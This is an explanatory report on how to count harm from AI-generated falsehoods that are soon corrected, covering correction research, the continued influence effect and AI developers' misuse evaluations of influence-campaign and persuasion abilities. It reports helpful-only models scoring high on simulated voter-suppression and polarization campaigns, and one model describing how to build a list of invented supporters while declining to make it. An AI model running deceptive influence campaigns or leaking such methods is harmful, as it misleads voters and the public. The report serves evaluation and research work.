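# Measuring harm from AI-generated falsehoods when corrections follow quickly

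## How a corrected falsehood can still do harm

An AI-generated falsehood is a false or misleading claim in text, images, audio or video that a generative AI system has made or altered. Researchers often call a falsehood disinformation when the people spreading it know it is false and misinformation when they do not, though *The Debunking Handbook 2020* (Lewandowsky, Cook et al., 2020), a guide to correcting false claims by 22 researchers, uses "misinformation" for both. Many AI-generated falsehoods are exposed within hours, because the person whose voice a clip imitates denies it or a fact-checker finds the original footage. AI companies and regulators try to judge in advance how much harm a model could help people do, and their estimates depend partly on how they count people who saw a falsehood but later learned the truth.

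### From exposure to action

In an invented case, an AI-generated video appears in a city's neighbourhood groups online at eight one morning. In it, a spokesperson for the water company warns that the tap water is poisonous. At eleven, the company announces that the video is fake.

The video causes harm only if a resident sees it (exposure), takes it to be true (belief) and then acts on it (action), for example by spending a day's wages on bottled water. People drop out at each step. Some scroll past, some recognise the fake, and some believe it but already have a week's bottled water at home.

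Fact-checkers use a version of this sequence to sort false claims by risk. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, a study by the charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) ask three questions about a claim. Would it give those who believe it a substantively false understanding? Do enough people believe it to bring about a particular consequence? Are those people able and motivated to act on it, now or after hearing similar claims repeated? They define a consequence as an objectively verifiable injury to the interests of a person, a group or society, which excludes false beliefs and passing frights. On this definition, the water video does not harm a resident who believes it for three hours and does nothing.

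Correcting a false belief does not necessarily change the views or actions it supported. *Correcting misinformation about the Russia-Ukraine War reduces false beliefs* reports experiments in which corrections made people's factual beliefs more accurate but did not change their views of the war.

A correction that reaches a resident before the video does may prevent the belief from forming. One that arrives between belief and action may stop the trip to the shop. After the trip, a correction can help only with whatever can still be reversed.

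All of this depends on the correction reaching that particular resident. The company's announcement at eleven does nothing for people who never see it. According to *Increasing Demand for Fact-Checking* (Graham and Porter, 2025), fact-checks persuade people to reject misinformation, but the people exposed to the misinformation rarely read them.

### Terms for the correction

Six terms describe what kind of correction people get and how well it works.

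| Term | Meaning | In the water case |
|---|---|---|
| Prebunking | Warning people before they see a falsehood, either about that claim or about the source or technique behind it | A week earlier, the council warns residents that hoaxers are faking videos of utility staff. |
| Labelling | Marking content as false or AI-generated at the moment people see it | The platform shows the words "made with AI" across the video as it plays. |
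| Debunking | Correcting a specific falsehood after people have seen it | The company texts its customers that the video is a fake and that the morning's tests found the water safe. |
| Correction delay | The time between a person's exposure to a falsehood and the arrival of its correction | A resident who watches the video at eight and gets the text at eleven has a delay of three hours. |
| Correction reach | The share of the people who saw the falsehood who also saw the correction | Of 100,000 people who watch the video, 90,000 read the text, so the reach is 90%. |
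| Residual share | The fraction of a falsehood's original effect that remains in people who have seen the correction | The video added five points to residents' fear of the water on a ten-point scale, and one of those points survives the text, so the residual share is 20%. |

Lewandowsky and colleagues use "prebunking" only for a warning that comes with a refutation. They also call this method inoculation, because it exposes people to a weakened dose of the misleading technique. They treat a bare warning separately, while the table uses "prebunking" for both. *Toolbox of individual-level interventions against online misinformation*, a review of 81 papers that sorts remedies into nine types, puts labels in a separate category.

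Correction delay varies by viewer, depending on when each person saw the falsehood. The company took three hours to respond, but a resident who opened the video at 10:55 waited only five minutes. Early viewers have the most time to act on the claim before it is corrected.

Residual share takes three groups to measure. Suppose researchers ask residents to rate the danger of the tap water from 0 to 10. Those who never saw the video average 2, those who saw only the video average 7, and those who saw the video and then the text average 3. The video's original effect is 7 − 2 = 5 points. The text removed 7 − 3 = 4 of these, which Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, call the correction effect. It left 3 − 2 = 1, which they call the misinformation persistence effect. So

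residual share = persistence effect ÷ (correction effect + persistence effect) = 1 ÷ (4 + 1) = 20%.

Most experiments cannot show how much of a falsehood's influence remains after a correction. A large correction effect alone does not show this, and 28% of the experiments on science misinformation that Chan and Albarracin collected yielded both a correction effect and a persistence effect. Another 45% yielded only the correction effect, and 27% only the persistence effect.

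The residual share is also an average, so the same 20% can reflect very different amounts of harm. Every resident might keep a fifth of the original fear, which may be too little to make anyone buy water. Or four in five residents might drop the fear completely while the rest distrust the company and keep buying water for months.

### Two simple ways of counting

The *uncorrected-exposure count* includes only people who saw the falsehood and never saw a correction. Using it means assuming that a correction cancels the harm, so that the residual share is zero and no harm occurred during the delay. The *all-exposure count* treats everyone who saw the falsehood as if no correction ever came. For the water video, the first count is 10,000 people and the second is 100,000.

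The two counts differ by the number of people the correction reached. If only 10,000 viewers had read the company's text, the counts would be 90,000 and 100,000, and the choice between them would hardly matter. The choice matters when a correction reaches nearly as many people as the falsehood did.

Corrections reduce false belief in most experiments, which supports the uncorrected-exposure count. A well-known meta-analysis, in which Chan and Albarracín (2023) pooled many studies, seemed to contradict this by concluding that attempts to debunk science misinformation were on average unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, traced that null result to the pooling of two different effects. The pooled score added the correction effect and subtracted the persistence effect, so a score near zero meant that corrections removed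 about as much of the falsehood's influence as they left behind. By that measure, about half of the influence remained after correction, though this estimate is rough because most of the experiments measured only one of the two effects.

Chan and Albarracin defend their pooling and do not dispute that corrections work. They estimate the correction effect alone at 0.39 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50). They suspect that this estimate is too high, because the pattern of published results suggests that researchers leave studies of ineffective corrections unpublished.

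The worry that corrections "backfire" and strengthen the false belief has mostly faded; Lewandowsky and colleagues conclude that this happens only occasionally. The findings also seem to apply to AI-generated text. In an experiment in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, participants relied on AI-generated misinformation about as much as on misinformation from humans, and debunking significantly reduced their reliance on it.

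The all-exposure count has a different justification, which is that many people never see the correction. On the social network X, volunteers can write corrections called Community Notes, which X displays under a post only once enough other contributors rate them helpful. *Fact-check?* (2026) covers 9,257 posts that X's chatbot, Grok, judged false when users asked about them. Contributors had written a note of some kind on 25.7% of these posts, but X displayed a note flagging the post on only 7.0%. The flagged posts had 11.1% of the likes, so popular falsehoods were only slightly more likely to be flagged. These figures depend on Grok's verdicts being correct and leave out other corrections, including Grok's own reply to the user who asked. They therefore don't directly measure how many people see a correction, but they do suggest that the 90% in the water case is generous.

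Corrections also vary in strength. In *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, Altay and colleagues (2025) showed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom real Facebook posts about COVID-19, some with a short comment underneath that called the post false. The comments lowered belief in the false posts by between 1% and 11%, depending on the country and on whether the comment linked to a fact-check, and most of these differences were not statistically significant. British participants hardly believed the posts to begin with, so there was little to correct. Altay and colleagues accept that professional fact-checks are effective, but note that they often arrive after much of the damage is done and that few people seek them out. Counting every exposure as harm assumes that the typical correction is more like one of these comments, or an unread fact-check, than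 a text message from the water company.

The bet looks reasonable for many falsehoods, and it fails when an official denial is quick, prominent and believed. The uncorrected-exposure count can fail even then, because harm can escape it by three routes:

- *Acts before the correction.* A resident buys the bottled water at nine and reads the company's text at eleven. The count leaves this resident out, though the money is gone.
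- *Influence that outlasts the correction.* Another resident accepts that the video was a fake and still feels uneasy about filling a baby's bottle from the tap. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, the lasting effect of false information on people's reasoning after they have seen a clear and credible correction. It is easy to miss. Lewandowsky and colleagues point out that corrections appear to work when researchers ask people directly about the false claim, while the claim can still shape answers to questions that touch it only indirectly.
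- *Distrust that spreads to true information.* A month later the company finds real contamination and tells everyone to boil their water. A resident who remembers the fake assumes that this is another one.

The all-exposure count includes the early purchases and the lingering unease, though it usually exaggerates them. It can miss the distrust, because it is made as if no correction came and so leaves out harm that the correction helped to cause. The resident ignores the genuine warning because they learned that the earlier one was fake.

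### Why the count can change a verdict about a model

A *misuse evaluation* tests how much an AI model could help someone do deliberate harm. Evaluators often run it on a *helpful-only model*, a version trained to refuse little, to learn what the model can do without its safeguards. The test needs a *threat model*, an explicit account of who would do harm, by what steps and with what result. For the water video, a threat model might describe a lone hoaxer who uses a model to write the script, clone the spokesperson's voice and run a hundred accounts that share the clip, causing a run on the shops. The evaluators then test the steps where the model could make a difference. AI companies use threat models for much graver dangers. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, maps actors, attack pathways and harms to see whether a model's abilities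 are nearing preset thresholds.

Someone has to turn a test result into a judgement about harm before anyone can act on it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, commits its signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm and to proceed with a model only if they find the risks acceptable. Harmful manipulation, one of four risks that every signatory must assess, includes distorting the beliefs of large populations by deception. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offers companies a template for policies that base this decision on evaluation results, threat modelling, the potential scale and probability of harm, and a safety margin. Estimating scale requires a rule for counting people, even if nobody has written the rule down.

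Suppose a company requires further safeguards before it releases any model that could be used to make a single hoax harming more than 50,000 people. Of the two models it tests, model A is most useful to hoaxers for making polished videos, which spread widely and draw a quick official denial. Model B is most useful to them for writing plain rumours, which circulate in private chat groups where no one corrects them.

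| | People who see the hoax | People who also see a correction | Uncorrected-exposure count | All-exposure count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, videos | 100,000 | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Model B, rumours | 40,000 | 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

Under the uncorrected-exposure count, both models pass, and B looks four times as dangerous as A. Under the all-exposure count, A fails, B passes, and the ranking reverses. An estimate between the two would need values for delay, reach and residual share, and a formula to combine them. For model A, the estimate depends mostly on what the 90,000 people did before the denial reached them. A is the more dangerous model if half of them had already emptied store shelves, but B probably is if they had only forwarded the clip to a relative and questioned whether it was true.

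## What current misuse tests measure: simulated campaigns and persuasion studies

The hypothetical company above knew how many people each hoax reached and how many of them later saw a correction. Developers who test real models before release don't know either number. They test whether a model can carry out the tasks in a campaign, or whether talking to it changes people's minds, and anyone who wants to estimate harm has to infer it from those results.

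### Anthropic's simulated campaigns

An influence operation is an attempt to sway public opinion by people who hide who they are or what they want. Anthropic's test of whether a model can run one first appeared in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company gave only to selected partners, largely because of its hacking skills. (A system card is the report on safety and abilities that a developer publishes with a model.) The test runs as follows:

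1. An imaginary user gives the model a goal. In the voter suppression scenario, the goal is to lower turnout and enthusiasm for a particular candidate through a fake grassroots campaign. In the domestic polarization scenario, it is to find the divisions in a society and inflame them with messages tailored to each group.
2. The model pursues the goal through software tools that imitate those of social media platforms. No real person sees anything it posts.
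3. The mock platforms push back with moderation and with what Anthropic calls "counter-engagement".
4. Anthropic checks the run against 70 success criteria for each scenario and reports the average share that the model met.

Anthropic ran the test on a helpful-only version. The fully trained version scored close to 0% because it generally refused the task at the start.

| Helpful-only model, April 2026 | Voter suppression | Domestic polarization |
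|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.4% | 33.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% |

Mythos Preview met about 42 of the 70 criteria in the first scenario and about 29 in the second. Anthropic concluded that the model still needed substantial human direction for most steps and could not manage a network of fake personas on its own. Outside evaluators got similar results.

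By September, Anthropic was using a new version of the test, which it had introduced with Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports results from this version. The simulated campaign now lasts several weeks and spans several platforms. The model can open or acquire accounts, post, and track how its posts perform, but it faces account bans and rate limits. Each scenario has three levels of difficulty, which differ in the number of personas, the choice of platforms and the length of the campaign. Anthropic runs each level eight times and reports the median score, out of 32, at the hardest level.

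| Helpful-only model, September 2026 | Voter suppression (of 32) | Domestic polarization (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

The two tables use different scales and different kinds of average, so the difference between 59.5% and 92% does not measure improvement. The second table alone shows quick progress, though. Mythos 5.1 scored at least five points higher than Mythos 5 in both scenarios, and any successor could gain only a few more.

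Anthropic compares these scores with two thresholds for harmful manipulation in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how the company meets the EU code described above and a Californian law on advanced AI. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run deceptive operations from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. For Tier 2, it must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

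The helpful-only Mythos 5.1 scored within the range Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company called the result inconclusive for two reasons. The test appears saturated, meaning the model scores so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates abilities near the threshold. Also, Claude models play the simulated users, but part of the Tier 2 definition concerns things that happen only to people, such as coming to trust someone.

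I would give these reasons different weight.

Because the test is saturated, it cannot place the model precisely. But a model near the ceiling has not been shown to fall below the threshold, and a cautious developer would treat it as above until a harder test showed that it was below. The objection about simulated users is stronger, because Claude models both write and read the posts, and nobody knows whether they are easier or harder to fool than people.

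Anthropic says it is strengthening its safeguards while it builds a more realistic test. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the next model's card, Mowshowitz (2026) makes the related complaint that readers need to know what higher score would have crossed Anthropic's biological-weapons threshold. The card for 5.2 again has a section on influence campaigns.

The verdict matters less in practice if the released model refuses. The fully trained versions of Mythos 5.1 refused both campaign scenarios. Anthropic also tested the model on 300 harmful requests about elections, and it gave a harmless response 99.67% of the time with no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). In longer conversations, it responded appropriately 90% of the time. When a user asked for a scene in a novel with a deceptive phone call about polling places, the model wrote the scene but left out the script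 of the call, because the script would work just as well outside the novel. Another user kept rewording a request for a list of invented supporters. The model kept declining, but while doing so it described how someone could make such a list.

A refusal stops a falsehood from being made, so it acts before any correction can. A harm estimate should therefore count it as lowering the chance that the campaign happens. It doesn't show how much harm the campaign would cause if it went ahead.

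### What a campaign score leaves out

Neither the uncorrected-exposure count nor the all-exposure count can be calculated from either version of Anthropic's test, because the score counts completed tasks, not people. Suppose a hoaxer uses a model that scores 29.5 out of 32, and the campaign reaches 200,000 people before fact-checkers expose it. If 150,000 of them see the fact-check, the uncorrected-exposure count is 50,000 and the all-exposure count is 200,000. If nobody sees it, both counts are 200,000, but the model's score is still 29.5.

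The obstacles in the simulation work differently from corrections. An account ban limits how many more people see a false post but does not inform those who have already seen it, whereas a correction can change what those people believe even if the post stays online. In this report's terms, bans reduce exposure, while corrections affect the correction delay, the correction reach and the residual share. Anthropic does not mention fact-checks or corrections in its descriptions of the test. The "counter-engagement" in the April version may have included simulated users who disputed the posts, which would be the closest equivalent to corrections, but Anthropic does not specify this.

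Starting with bans is practical because Anthropic wants to know whether a model can adapt to obstacles and keep a campaign running, and software can reliably imitate a ban. Whether a person believes a denial is much harder to simulate, for the same reason that Anthropic distrusts its simulated users as a measure of trust and belief.

The definition of Tier 2 is more relevant to what remains after a correction, because Anthropic lists whether a change in belief persists after the interaction as one of the missing outcomes. However, persistence over time differs from persistence after a correction. A belief can fade within a month without being corrected, or survive a correction that arrives five minutes later. Only persistence after a correction bears on the residual share.

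The words "without the target's awareness" also raise a problem. Someone who learns that a friendly stranger online was a fake persona may still hold the opinion the persona encouraged. Read literally, the definition might not cover that remaining belief, because the person now knows about the manipulation. Anthropic uses the phrase to describe what a model can do and has no rule for counting victims, so the definition is not a count of uncorrected exposures. But anyone who based a harm estimate on it would have to decide whether to include that person.

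### Tests on human participants

In studies Google DeepMind published in March 2026, 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India interacted with a model about public policy, finance or health. The researchers distinguished the model's propensity, or how often it used manipulative tactics, from its efficacy, or how well it changed what participants believed and did.

The model used manipulative tactics when the researchers told it to, and it changed people's beliefs and behaviour. More frequent manipulation was not consistently associated with more success. Results also differed between topics and countries, so Google DeepMind tests each high-stakes setting separately instead of giving a model one general persuasiveness score.

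These studies fill the gap that Anthropic acknowledges in its own test, at least for conversations. They measure effects within the experiment, but their main results don't include how much of the effect remained after a correction. A persuasion experiment with a comparison group can measure the original effect, but measuring the share that remains would require another group that also saw a correction.

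The studies also don't imply either simple count on their own, because they report an effect per participant. Multiplying that effect by the number of people a real campaign reached, with no further adjustment, would produce an all-exposure count. That calculation would go beyond the studies, and it would also assume that people respond outside an experiment as they do inside it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI persuades very well in experiments but finds no evidence of comparable persuasion in the real world. In a study of nearly 20,000 policy conversations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, AI moved people's views about five points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Another study, of voters before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, found effects several times larger than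 those of typical political advertisements. An earlier pooled analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 found AI about as persuasive as humans, though results varied widely by model, topic and format.

Corrections are only one of several possible explanations. Participants in an experiment have agreed to pay attention, whereas a voter can stop reading. Real audiences also hear from the other side. Small shifts in opinion are hard to detect outside experiments, so a lack of evidence is weaker support for "no effect" than it sounds. Most of this research also concerns opinions about policy, where there may be no single false claim to correct, since an AI can change someone's mind about a tax with accurate arguments.

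One older test did follow up with its participants. For the system card of GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in the United States about their political opinions after they had heard AI-generated audio clips or talked with the model. A week later, the remaining effect was close to zero, at 0.8% for the conversations and −0.72% for the clips. OpenAI then played the participants clips arguing the opposite side to undo any remaining persuasion, but it did not survey them again, so the study didn't measure the effect of a correction.

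### Fresh claims every week

InfoOps Bench, a benchmark from July 2026, tests models on claims that are currently circulating and draws new ones every week. It scores models on compliance, meaning whether they do what a request asks, and on fact-checking. Weekly renewal helps because a fixed list of falsehoods goes stale, and a newer model may have seen the published fact-checks during training and so recognise a claim it could not have checked.

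This is the only evaluation discussed here that includes fact-checking in its score, but the model does the checking. A good result suggests that the model could help a fact-checker work faster, which might shorten the correction delay. The score doesn't measure how many people would see the correction or believe it. A high score is also not evidence that the model's falsehoods do little harm, because a model that is good at spotting false claims could still be willing to write them.

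### OpenAI's move from testing to policing

OpenAI once treated persuasion as a danger to measure before releasing a model. Its Preparedness Framework, its policy for the most severe risks, listed persuasion in December 2023 alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. A model rated "critical", the highest level, could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" on this scale.

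Some of its tests used simulated targets, as Anthropic's does. In one called MakeMePay, a model playing a con artist tried to get money out of a second model, which had been told it had received $100. Other tests asked people to compare a model's arguments with ones people had written on an internet forum. None of these scores can be converted into a number of people harmed, and none of the tests included a correction.

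In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it tracks under the framework. It said it would instead address the risk through its rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, originating in Russia and since banned, that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* reported on two more operations, one Russian and one Iranian, that used fake journalists and a fake think tank to spread geopolitical messages. It discusses the impact of each operation separately.

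Real operations have an actual audience, which gives studies of them a large advantage over simulations. In its first report on such operations, in May 2024, OpenAI graded them on the Breakout Scale, which its investigator Ben Nimmo had devised earlier. The scale has six categories. The lowest is for material that stays on one platform and within the community where it started, and the highest is for material that prompts a policy response, other concrete action, or a call for violence. None of the operations in the report scored above category 2.

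The Breakout Scale ranks operations by how far and where their falsehoods spread, and a later correction does not lower the grade. The all-exposure count is also unaffected by corrections, but it counts the people exposed. The British fact-checkers instead ask whether a claim leads to a verifiable injury, and an operation can reach a mainstream audience without injuring anyone.

Of the documents discussed here, the 2025 framework comes closest to stating an assumption about whether harm can be undone. It tracks a risk only if, among other conditions, the severe harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. This condition applies to every kind of risk, including biological and cyber threats, and OpenAI does not present it as a claim about fact-checks. Readers who think a prompt denial repairs the damage will exclude most AI-generated falsehoods as remediable, while those who think of the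 resident who has already spent a day's wages on bottled water, or of a voter misled on the morning of an election, will see harm that is immediate and that no denial reverses.

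## What remains after a retraction: the warehouse fire experiments

None of these misuse tests examined people who had heard a falsehood and then its correction. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1980s, mostly with invented news stories. The best-known story is about a warehouse fire, and the continued influence effect got its name from research on it.

### The warehouse fire

Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, gave 64 students at the University of Michigan a booklet about the investigation of the fire. They adapted it from a 1988 experiment by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow. The students read its 13 short messages, one to a page, at their own pace and without turning back.

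In the fifth message, a control group read that a storage closet was empty. The other students read that it contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders, which suggested that carelessness had caused the fire. A later message from a police investigator retracted this, saying the closet had been empty before the fire. Some students read the retraction on the next page. Others read it six pages after that, once they knew how the fire had behaved.

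The students then wrote down what they remembered, did an unrelated task for ten minutes and filled in a questionnaire. Some questions tested facts, and ten others asked them to draw their own conclusions, such as what could have caused the explosions, why the fire was so intense or why an insurer might refuse a claim. Students who had completely discarded the information about paint and gas should have answered these ten much as the control group did.

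| Average per student | Control group | Retraction on the next page | Retraction six pages later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusions that fit careless storage | 1.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| References to the paint or gas cylinders | 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Share who recalled the retraction | – | 90.9% | 100% |

Students in both corrected groups drew on the false cause roughly three times as often as the control group did. The two corrected groups did not differ significantly, so an immediate retraction worked no better than a late one. The pattern was the same when Johnson and Seifert left out the few students who had not recalled the retraction, so forgetting doesn't explain the result. In a longer 1994 paper, Johnson and Seifert again found that an immediate correction left as many false conclusions as a later one.

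These results show that some of the false claim's effect remained after the retraction. We can't calculate what share remained, because every group that read about the paint also saw a retraction. Corrected students made between 1.7 and 2.5 more references to the paint and gas than the control group did, which could be most of the original effect or a small part of it. In later experiments of this type, which included a group that saw the false claim but no retraction, a retraction alone typically cut references to the claim by half at most.

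Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers. For each of six questions, participants divided ten points among four possible answers, one of which fit the false cause. Those who had read the claim and its retraction gave that answer an average of 21.7 out of 60 points. Those who had read only that the closet was empty gave it 15.8, close to the 15 expected from an even split.

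Psychologists usually divide such a difference between groups by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary, and call the result *d*. When *d* is 1, the average person in one group scores higher than about 84% of the other group. Laurent and colleagues got a *d* of 0.69, compared with 1.52 in the original experiment. With so few participants, the true value could be anywhere from 0.08 to 1.29.

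They also discuss a 2019 experiment by Connor Desai and Reimers that found no difference between the groups. Its control group read a retraction that named the paint and gas cylinders but never read the original claim. Connor Desai and Reimers concluded that the retraction alone had put the idea into people's heads. Laurent and colleagues point out that the same result could also mean the correction worked. If Connor Desai and Reimers are right, a denial can itself do harm, because some residents who missed the water video would first learn of the supposed poison from the company's text.

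### Why people keep using a claim they know is false

A retraction that removes the paint and gas leaves the fire without a cause. *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes an account in which readers build a mental model of an event and update it as they learn more. A gap in the model is uncomfortable, so people may prefer a complete but wrong account to a correct but incomplete one. Johnson and Seifert's 1994 paper supports this idea, because readers relied less on the false cause when they received another to replace it. In a separate conference paper, Johnson and Seifert found that readers kept using discredited information when it explained what had happened, but not when the story mentioned it only in passing.

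For the water company, this means that "the video is fake" is a weak correction for a resident whose tap water smelled of chlorine that morning, because the resident still wants to know why it smelled. A text that gives the test results and the real reason for the smell leaves less for the false claim to explain. In its consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, the American Psychological Association similarly says that debunking works best when it includes a detailed reason why the claim is wrong.

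Another account, described by Laurent and colleagues, is that the false claim may stay in memory and come to mind automatically when something triggers it, while the correction takes effort to retrieve. That fits the finding in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* that corrections help most when people recognise that they have seen the claim corrected. But people who remember a retraction can still rely on the false claim, as they did in the fire experiment and in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010). They may be able to recall the retraction when a researcher asks about it, yet not think of it when answering a question about explosions.

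People may also keep relying on a retracted claim because they drew conclusions from it before the correction arrived and fail to revise them all when they discard the claim. Johnson and Seifert tested this explanation by varying the timing of the retraction. Students who read it on the page after the claim had hardly any time to draw conclusions and knew almost nothing yet about the fire, but they relied on the false cause as much as students who read it later. Earlier conclusions are therefore not necessary for the effect.

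The effects that remain after a correction may matter more when a falsehood leads people to draw many conclusions. In *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) had 263 American adults read a news article about a fictional fraud and gave half of them a correction afterwards. They measured whether participants believed the article and what they thought of the person in it, including their character and likely behaviour. Belief in the fraud was easier to reverse than the beliefs inferred from it. A second study of 429 Dutch adults found the same, whichever format the correction took.

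van Huijstee and colleagues suggest that a correction often does not logically address what people inferred. An article can establish that someone did not commit a fraud without establishing that the person is honest. Similarly, the water company's text contradicts the belief that the water is poisonous, but it doesn't contradict the belief that the company would hide a poisoning. A researcher who asked residents only whether the video was real would measure the part of its effect that is easiest to correct.

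People may also doubt the correction itself. *When Corrections Don't Stick* (2026) reports an experiment in which 215 people read statements about genetically modified food, one of them false. A correction reduced their reliance on the false statement but did not eliminate it. The proposed explanation is that people update cautiously when they are uncertain, rather than failing to revise their memories. However, the correction worked equally well whether or not participants believed it, which fits this explanation poorly because a cautious reader should give more weight to a correction that seems true.

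### How much remains on average

Pooled analyses of many experiments report very different effect sizes, partly because they measure different things. The table converts their published figures to standard deviations where necessary, but only approximately.

| Analysis | What it measures | Size in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017 | Effect of the falsehood before any correction | 2.41 to 3.08 |
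| Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017 | Correction effect (corrected people against uncorrected people) | 1.14 to 1.33 |
| Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017 | Persistence effect (corrected people against people who never saw the falsehood) | 0.75 to 1.06 |
| Walter and Murphy, 2018 | Correction effect | 0.75 |
| Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020 | Persistence effect | 0.10 |

*Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) pooled 52 samples with 6,878 participants. Dividing its persistence effect by the sum of the correction and persistence effects suggests that roughly 40% of a falsehood's effect remains after correction. This calculation assumes that the sum equals the falsehood's original effect, but the sum is between 1.89 and 2.39, below even the lowest estimate of the original effect. The three figures need not add up because they don't all come from the same experiments. Dividing persistence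 by the original effect instead gives between 24% and 44%.

Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, found much less persistence across 32 studies with 6,527 participants. The correlation was −0.05, which is barely statistically significant and is about a tenth of a standard deviation. This is the effect that remained after correction, so calculating what share persisted requires knowing the size of the original effect. A tenth of a standard deviation is 20% of an original effect of 0.5 standard deviations, but only about 4% of one as large as those in the 2017 analysis.

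The choice of falsehood probably explains some of these differences. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, found a correlation of 0.48 between corrections and lower belief when researchers had made up the falsehood, but only 0.14 for real-world falsehoods. An AI-generated video making a new claim about a local water company may be closer to the invented kind, since nobody has believed the claim for years, but one that seems to confirm an old rumour about the company is probably closer to the real-world kind.

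Publication habits distort the averages in both directions. Chan and Albarracin found signs that studies of ineffective corrections are missing, which makes the residual share look too small, and that researchers who study persistence leave small persistence effects unpublished, which makes it look too large. In *Meaningless Means #4*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, Simmons (2025) separates correction from persistence in the science data and gets 0.48 and −0.39. Simmons tells readers not to cite either number, because the studies behind each average differ too much to produce a meaningful mean, and advises reading the individual studies instead.

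The pooled analyses are more useful for identifying what weakens a correction. Chan, Jones and colleagues found more persistence when people had thought of their own reasons for the false claim, which fits the account based on earlier conclusions. More detailed corrections went with larger correction effects and, surprisingly, with more persistence. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections were less effective when people had met the claim several times or when the correction came after a delay. The finding about delay doesn't necessarily contradict the fire experiment, where the longer delay was six pages of reading.

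Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked less well when the falsehood came from a credible source and better when the source of the falsehood issued the correction. Both findings matter for AI fakes that imitate a real person. A hoaxer who clones the spokesperson's voice borrows the spokesperson's credibility, but the real spokesperson can then deny the message, and residents may react much as if the source had retracted it. The averages don't show which effect is stronger.

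### False accusations and belief echoes

*Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2016) reports three experiments on negative claims about politicians. A claim still affected participants' attitudes after a correction had discredited it, even when the correction came immediately. Thorson calls these lasting attitudes "belief echoes". They are a special case of the continued influence effect in which the false belief is gone but the dislike it caused remains.

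In a dissertation on the same subject, Thorson describes two ways this can happen. A negative claim can affect people's feelings more strongly than its correction does, largely without their noticing. People can also reason their way to the echo, accepting that the accusation is false but taking the fact that somebody made it as a sign that other bad things about the politician are true.

Mickelberg and colleagues describe a study by Thorson in which a candidate was falsely accused of taking donations from a convicted felon. The accusation's effect outlasted the correction only when the candidate belonged to the party the participant opposed. This suggests that an accusation has a more lasting effect when it matches what people already suspect.

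Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, removed most cues about party. In two online experiments, several hundred Americans read mock social media posts about fictional candidates. Some candidates faced an accusation of misconduct paired with a refutation, some faced an accusation paired with an irrelevant post, and others faced no accusation. Participants rated candidates with a refuted accusation about half a standard deviation lower than candidates with no accusation, and were less likely to choose them in a simulated vote. The lower ratings persisted even when participants later correctly recognised all the posts they had seen, so forgetting the refutation does not explain them. The effects were larger among people who relied more on intuition, knew less about digital media or were younger, but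 did not differ by political orientation.

In three experiments with about 300 Americans each, Mickelberg and colleagues found that less of a claim's effect remained after a retraction. Participants read 27 statements about a man called John. One group read that John had done something bad, another read the same claim and later its retraction, and a third read a neutral statement instead. Comparing the three groups gives the residual share for each claim, the fraction of its effect that remains after the retraction.

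| False claim about John | Change in likability (scale of 1 to 7), uncorrected | Change after retraction | Residual share, likability | Residual share, inference questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had an affair with his best friend's wife | −0.74 | −0.15 | 20% | 6% |
| Kicked his dog hard in the head | −1.51 | −0.31 | 21% | 12% |
| Cut down his neighbours' tree | −0.69 | +0.08 | None | Under 1% |

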